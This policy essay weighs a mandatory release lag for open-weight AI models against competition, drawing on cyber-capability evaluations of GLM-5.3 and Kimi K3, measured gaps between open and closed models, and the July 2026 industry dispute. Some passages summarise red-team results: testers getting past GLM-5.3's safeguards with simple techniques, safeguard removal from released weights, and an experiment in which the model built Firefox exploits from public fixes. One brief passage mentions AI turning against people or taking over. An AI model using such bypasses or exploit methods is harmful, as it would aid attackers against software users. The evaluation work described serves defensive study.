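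These results supported the view that open models were some way behind the dangerous level, but they were soon out of date. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and by late October Moonshot had a successor to K3 (Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. They concluded that its release significantly increased the capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but government testers also rated the model highly. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

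Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Claude's advantage in this comparison matters less than it seems to, because anyone with GLM-5.3's weights can remove its safeguards altogether. Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering, but no current method withstands every attack, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. For now, anyone deciding whether to release weights should assume that attackers will have the model without its safeguards.

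*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from published security fixes to attack Firefox. Users receive such fixes some time after they are published, and in the meantime attackers can use them to find the hole. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read any file on the victim's computer. The attack took about $1,000 worth of computing and worked on all six Firefox releases the team tried. According to a Russian summary of the full report, it took 12 to 48 hours each time, and a similar attempt on Chrome failed after the team had spent about $100,000.

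Lambert made the main rebuttal to the warnings about GLM-5.3 in the same October article where he noted the lack of visible harm from the model. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but not a new kind of danger. He also pointed out that events could test the prediction that open models would cripple important computer systems.

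A run of serious vulnerability disclosures, which became known as "Black October", soon made Lambert less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He still thought that finding an exploit was only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, for instance, a criminal would also have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. The disclosures don't settle the matter, because people can find flaws with closed models too, and defenders disclose flaws to get them fixed.

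In 2025 Brooks could call the help that such models might give attackers negligible, but that is hard to do after the Firefox experiment. Still, October's disclosures and reported hacks fit Lambert's prediction of an acceleration better than they fit talk of disaster. Brooks also has a reply, because the attack in the experiment depended on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, and software companies can shorten that delay. Epoch AI urged them to do so, according to the Russian summary. Where this is enough, it is less burdensome than holding back models.

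### The case for warning time

The best argument for a lag is that it guarantees a set period in which a capability exists only in closed models, so that defenders can repair software and governments can decide what to do. That period ends permanently once the weights of an equally capable model are public. The argument does not depend on proof that open models have done harm.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the value of the existing gap between closed and open models, which he puts at about six months. He is thinking mainly of AI systems that might turn against people. If developers had closed models under control but open ones were dangerous, he writes, the closed models would have six months to "warn us, prepare for the danger, and chart a strategy".

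However, Alexander does not want to restrict open weights now. He thinks that governments rarely act against a threat in advance but react strongly, even excessively, after the first serious incident. Campaigners should therefore save their influence for dangers where acting after the first incident would be too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, but not hacking, which he expects to cause billions of dollars of damage before governments step in. He is also fairly relaxed about bioterrorism. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably come before an enormous one.

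He admits that AI might improve so fast that nobody attempts an attack in between. Waiting for a first incident also leaves existing copies in circulation. A government that bans open weights after an attack can stop the next release, but everyone else who downloaded the attacker's model will still have it. Waiting is therefore safe only if the models already released could not cause a catastrophe.

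A deliberate lag would also have to give more warning time than the existing gap does. Alexander expects that gap to stay at around six months. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. A one-year rule would roughly double the warning time and stop it from shrinking further. But the open models that set these figures are Chinese, so if only American developers had to wait, attackers could use the Chinese models instead and the rule would add almost no warning time.

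### Testing instead of waiting

Whether anyone can meet Brooks's demand for evidence before an irreversible release depends on what counts as evidence. If it means harm that has already happened, nobody can meet the demand in time for a new capability, except by pointing to misuse of closed models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm "could be a costly mistake". If it means a demonstration of what a model can do, the demand is reasonable. OpenAI tested gpt-oss in this way before releasing it, and the British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights. Brooks writes of weighing "proven risks", which suggests that he means harm that has already happened, but he would also accept compulsory outside evaluations, which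 makes sense only if demonstrations count as evidence.

Testing has a clear advantage over a fixed delay because the result can affect the decision. The July results gave little reason to hold Kimi K3 back for a year, but tests of GLM-5.3 a month later gave good reason for caution. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Hassabis's 2026 plan also relies on tests.

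MacCarthy argues that testing an open model's safeguards is worthwhile even though users can remove them, because people can also remove a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. A better answer to people who think such tests are pointless is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did. MacCarthy would also ban models that fail, and thinks the government could enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the cloud companies. That would make a failed model harder to get, but would not reach copies that people had already downloaded abroad.

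But a supporter of a lag can reasonably say that a few weeks of testing is no substitute for a year of closed use. Testers look for the dangers they have thought of, so they can miss problems that emerge when millions of users try things nobody planned. Testers also have limited time. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not try every way of improving their performance, and attackers can keep trying for years after a release.

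A developer could test a model first and then wait for as long as the results require. Z.ai's two-week delay was a small step in this direction. According to Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, quoted by Baptista and Chen, it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds. The Firefox experiment suggests how a delay could be more useful. GLM-5.3's attacks relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in its 27 October release after Epoch AI reported it. If Z.ai had found the flaw before releasing the weights, it could have waited until Firefox users had the fix, which would probably have taken weeks rather than a year.

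## The argument that a lag protects the leading companies

Even if a delay makes people safer, it could do more harm than good if it leaves a few companies in control of technology that everyone else needs. Many opponents of a lag expect this because they think businesses, schools and governments will come to depend on frontier AI, which only a few companies can afford to build. The main check on those companies' power to dictate prices and terms is the prospect that somebody will release an equally good model for anyone to use. A deliberate lag would remove that prospect for as long as it lasted.

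In his 2023 essay, Andreessen warned against a "government-protected cartel" of big AI companies, shielded from competitors by false claims about risk. Brooks uses the phrase "digital feudalism" for a world in which everyone else rents AI from a few owners. Delangue objects to regulating weights instead of the apps built on them. "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars," he wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. He argues that restricting weights would hurt everyone who builds on them, such as a laboratory adapting an open model to study rare diseases. Under a lag, though, that laboratory would still have an older model.

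How much this matters depends on how many people need the newest models, and some of the lag's opponents have suggested that most do not. Hugging Face and a16z signed a July 2026 letter, organised by Nvidia, that recommends "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using cheaper, specialised models for everything else. Lambert, who supports open models, makes a similar distinction in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). He expects open models to have most influence on research and on the spread of AI around the world, while many people, including him, keep paying for the best closed model. The competition argument is therefore strongest for work where being a few months behind is a serious disadvantage, such as programming or security.

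### How long customers would wait

A lag harms competition only if it is longer than the delay that exists anyway. Epoch AI measured that delay for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test was generous, because the open model only had to score higher in 5 per cent of the comparisons when the researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results. When they required its score to be higher outright, the gap grew to six months.

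Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a seven-month gap on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Who measured | What they measured | Open models or period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
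| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading closed labs do not always release their strongest models.

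Suppose open models trail closed ones by six months. A three-month rule would change nothing, because no open developer could catch up soon enough to break it. A twelve-month rule would keep an equally good open model off the market for another six months. If a company charges a customer $1,000 a month until an open rival arrives and $400 a month afterwards, the customer pays an extra $3,600 without a rule and $7,200 under the twelve-month rule. If the gap were four months, the same rule would add eight months of higher prices instead of six, so a fixed lag would cost customers more as open developers got better.

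The example assumes that only an open model can bring the price down, but closed companies also compete with each other. By late May 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had closed models that scored between 155 and 160 on Epoch AI's index, while the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored just under 152. A customer unhappy with one of these companies could switch to another without waiting for an open model. This competition can lower prices, but it doesn't let customers run a model privately or keep using it after the developer withdraws it.

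Another objection is that training costs keep most competitors out whether or not there is a lag. Frontier models are extremely expensive to train, but following them has been much cheaper. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI used eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, an open model that came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. A lag would therefore restrict companies that can afford to follow the frontier but not to lead it.

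A lag might also make some developers give up on open release. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate from Hugging Face data that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers who open their models must therefore expect longer-term gains, and these could shrink if every model they released was already a year out of date. But Google and OpenAI have released open models that were well behind their best closed ones, so some companies evidently find it worthwhile to release weaker models.

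### The $25 billion claim

As part of the economic case, a16z wrote in April 2026 that switching from closed models to open ones would have cut average prices by over 70 per cent in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. Both figures come from a simulation in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, by the economists Nagle and Yue (2025). They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models and handles just under 1 per cent of the market.

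For each week of summer 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that had a cheaper open alternative with a better score on a standard benchmark. They then calculated how much less would have been spent if all of those closed models' users had switched. Spending would have fallen by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on the benchmark and on how they chose among the alternatives, with a median of about 71 per cent. They assumed that the whole market resembled OpenRouter and applied the median to an estimated $35.1 billion of spending in 2025, which gave savings of $24.8 billion.

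The simulation uses only prices and benchmark scores. It leaves out switching costs, reliability and trust in the supplier. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports that Nagle accepts switching costs can be significant. Reliability and trust may be why so many customers stayed with closed models, which still had about 80 per cent of usage on OpenRouter and 96 per cent of revenue.

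The main problem with citing these savings in the debate about a lag is that customers could already have made them by using cheaper open models, but most did not. A twelve-month rule would have delayed some of those models, including gpt-oss-120b, but Nagle and Yue did not estimate how much of the savings depended on recent releases.

They did estimate what would happen if open models disappeared, which is closer to the question. Users of open models would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year, or 1 to 3.5 per cent of total spending. The figure is so much smaller partly because few people used open models and partly because cheap closed alternatives existed, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

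This second estimate is probably too low, because it takes the closed companies' prices as fixed. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold those prices down. They found 16 competing companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while the five services offering Claude Sonnet 4 all charged the same price. Their estimate also leaves out the value of fine-tuning and of research that builds on open models.

The market has changed a lot since 2025. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tunguz (2026) reports that open models account for 69 per cent of usage on OpenRouter, up from the figure of about 20 per cent that Nagle and Yue found. If open models disappeared now, many more customers would notice. But the best ones are no longer so cheap. Tunguz also reports that in July 2026 the median open model near the frontier cost only about 15 per cent less than GPT-5.2, though the cheapest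 cost about 90 per cent less.

Some of those involved have a stake in the debate. a16z invests in OpenRouter, and Nagle is chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. But Nagle and Yue are open about the limits of their estimates, and most of the problems arise when people quote the $25 billion figure without mentioning those limits.

### Project Tapestry

LeCun worries more about culture than about prices. In the UN speech that Belshaw transcribed, he predicted that AI assistants would come to supply nearly all the information people receive. He argued that languages, cultures and democracy would suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled those assistants, because every AI system is biased in some way. He wants people to have many assistants to choose from for the same reason they need a varied press.

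His proposed solution is Project Tapestry. He failed to interest Meta's leaders in the idea, and after leaving the company he started the project with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI. Each participating country, university or company would train a shared model on its own computers, using its own cultural material. Participants would combine what each copy had learned by exchanging parameter vectors, which are lists of the model's weights, rather than the material itself. Anyone could then fine-tune the finished model for a particular language or purpose. The first workshop, held in Paris in May 2026, attracted participants from countries including India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and several EU members, and from companies including Nvidia and IBM.

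A lag would be awkward for a project like Tapestry. A company that had to wait a year to release its weights could sell access to its model in the meantime. Tapestry's participants would have the weights throughout training, and anyone can join by signing up online, so it is hard to say when the model would count as released. To comply, the project would have to restrict membership or train only models already behind the frontier.

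It is less clear that LeCun's goals require a frontier model. An assistant that speaks excellent Kazakh might be useful in Kazakhstan even if it were a year old. LeCun answers that "people will just use the best system that's around". If so, a permanently inferior open model would be a poor defence against foreign companies. But existing open models are already inferior, so they have the same problem. LeCun expects a worldwide collaboration to overtake the closed companies, much as open-source software replaced proprietary systems on internet servers. Lambert thinks open models could still win at the frontier but will most likely stay six to nine months behind.

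### The July 2026 dispute

These arguments became a public dispute after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs that it suspected of distilling American models. It was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

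On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and many other companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open weights create competition in models, chips, cloud services and applications, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused it of using safety to protect its business.

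The signatories included large companies as well as small ones, and Forlini pointed out that nearly all of them had a commercial reason to oppose a ban. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, wanted Chinese competition to push prices down. OpenAI may have been worried about the government deciding which models it could sell. Hugging Face and a16z had stakes too. The signatories may still be right about competition, but powerful companies have reasons to lobby on both sides.

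Google and OpenAI could also sign the letter and still keep their newest models closed without breaking any commitment, because the signatories opposed government restrictions but did not promise to release their own best models. Companies may prefer a voluntary lag to one required by law, since they can shorten it whenever a rival's release makes that profitable.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He agreed that open models strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and give customers more control. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He acknowledged that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal. He asked for safety tests, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against industrial-scale distillation.

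### LeCun's accusation

LeCun went further than Sacks on 22 November. He wrote on X that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, in order to stay in control (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei telling Congress that developers cannot monitor or withdraw a model after releasing its weights. The video came from a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, more than three years earlier, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

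The GPT-2 episode partly supports LeCun. In February 2019, when Amodei was a research director at OpenAI, the company announced the model but released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. It released the full model that November. 凤凰网 reports that when Cornell researchers tested how credible people found the models' writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a version half its size scored 6.72. Holding back the full model for the extra months therefore probably prevented little harm.

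But a mistaken warning is not evidence of a plot, and OpenAI did release the model. Amodei was also right in what he told the Senate about weights, and the signatories of the July letter say much the same. LeCun's claim about Amodei's motives conflicts with Amodei's explicit statement in July, and LeCun has produced no evidence that the statement is false.

Lambert (2026) makes a more specific charge of regulatory capture, which does not depend on a secret wish for a ban. He argues in *6 months to live for open models* that Anthropic's campaign against distillation would in effect remove almost all Chinese open models from the American market, to Anthropic's benefit. Amodei denies wanting that, but he says distillation can bring Chinese labs "to within a few months of the US frontier". If he is right, stopping it would lengthen the observed lag and give closed companies more time without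 an open rival, even without a rule about open release. Amodei has a national security reason for wanting to stop distillation, since he fears that China's government will overtake the United States in military AI. The policy could be justified on those grounds and still be very good for Anthropic's business.

### What Washington has done

Lambert warned on 12 July that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay open models much stronger than GLM-5.2. By early December, the government had not publicly announced any such measure. In August, the White House and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary review that lasts up to 30 days and apparently exempts open-weight models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the rules.

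Some open developers fear that an exemption from the review could hurt them, even though it lets them release a model without waiting. Customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed, and the makers of open models are unsure whether they can ask for a review. A rule can therefore favour the leading companies without delaying anyone else. Nolan also mentions the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would give oversight of frontier AI to a civilian agency, whose rules the public could at least see.

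### Whether a national lag would help China

Many opponents add that if the United States imposed a lag on its own developers, it would cede open AI to China. According to The Next Web, Delangue told CNBC that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, the largest share of any country. a16z worries that whoever supplies the models others build on will influence the values built into them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise warns that American rules penalising open models would leave other countries to lead in them.

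A national lag would probably increase China's advantage. If Chinese open models trailed the frontier by six months and American ones had to trail it by twelve, developers who wanted the best open model would choose a Chinese one. However, China took the lead without such a rule. a16z partly blames American politicians, whose early hostility to open models "likely" discouraged developers. The companies' own choices probably mattered at least as much. Lambert noted in February that the leading open models had almost always been Meta's until about a year earlier and had all been Chinese since then. This supports Brooks's complaint that American companies were giving up the open frontier voluntarily.

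Delangue's larger prediction has less support so far. He said he would not be surprised if China began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. But Epoch AI found early in 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. Its October measurement for hacking also doesn't suggest that China was about to take the lead.

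The argument about China also weakens the argument about competition. If only American developers had to wait, American customers could still download Chinese models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would still have open rivals about six months behind them. A national lag would fully protect those companies only if the government also banned Chinese models. Even without a ban, the lag would give them some protection, because some customers, such as government agencies, may be unwilling or unable to use Chinese models.

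Supporters of a lag can reply that these problems call for an international rule. Lambert agrees that only a global agreement could limit the progress of open models, but thinks the world is not close to one. Amodei is a little more hopeful. He accepts that safety testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest. Z.ai's two-week delay slightly supports his view.

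A worldwide twelve-month lag would be much harder to agree on than tests for a few dangerous capabilities. It would also fully restore the competition problem, because customers everywhere would lose the Chinese models that now compete with American closed ones. An agreement based on such tests would restrict only the models that failed them and leave other open models on the market.
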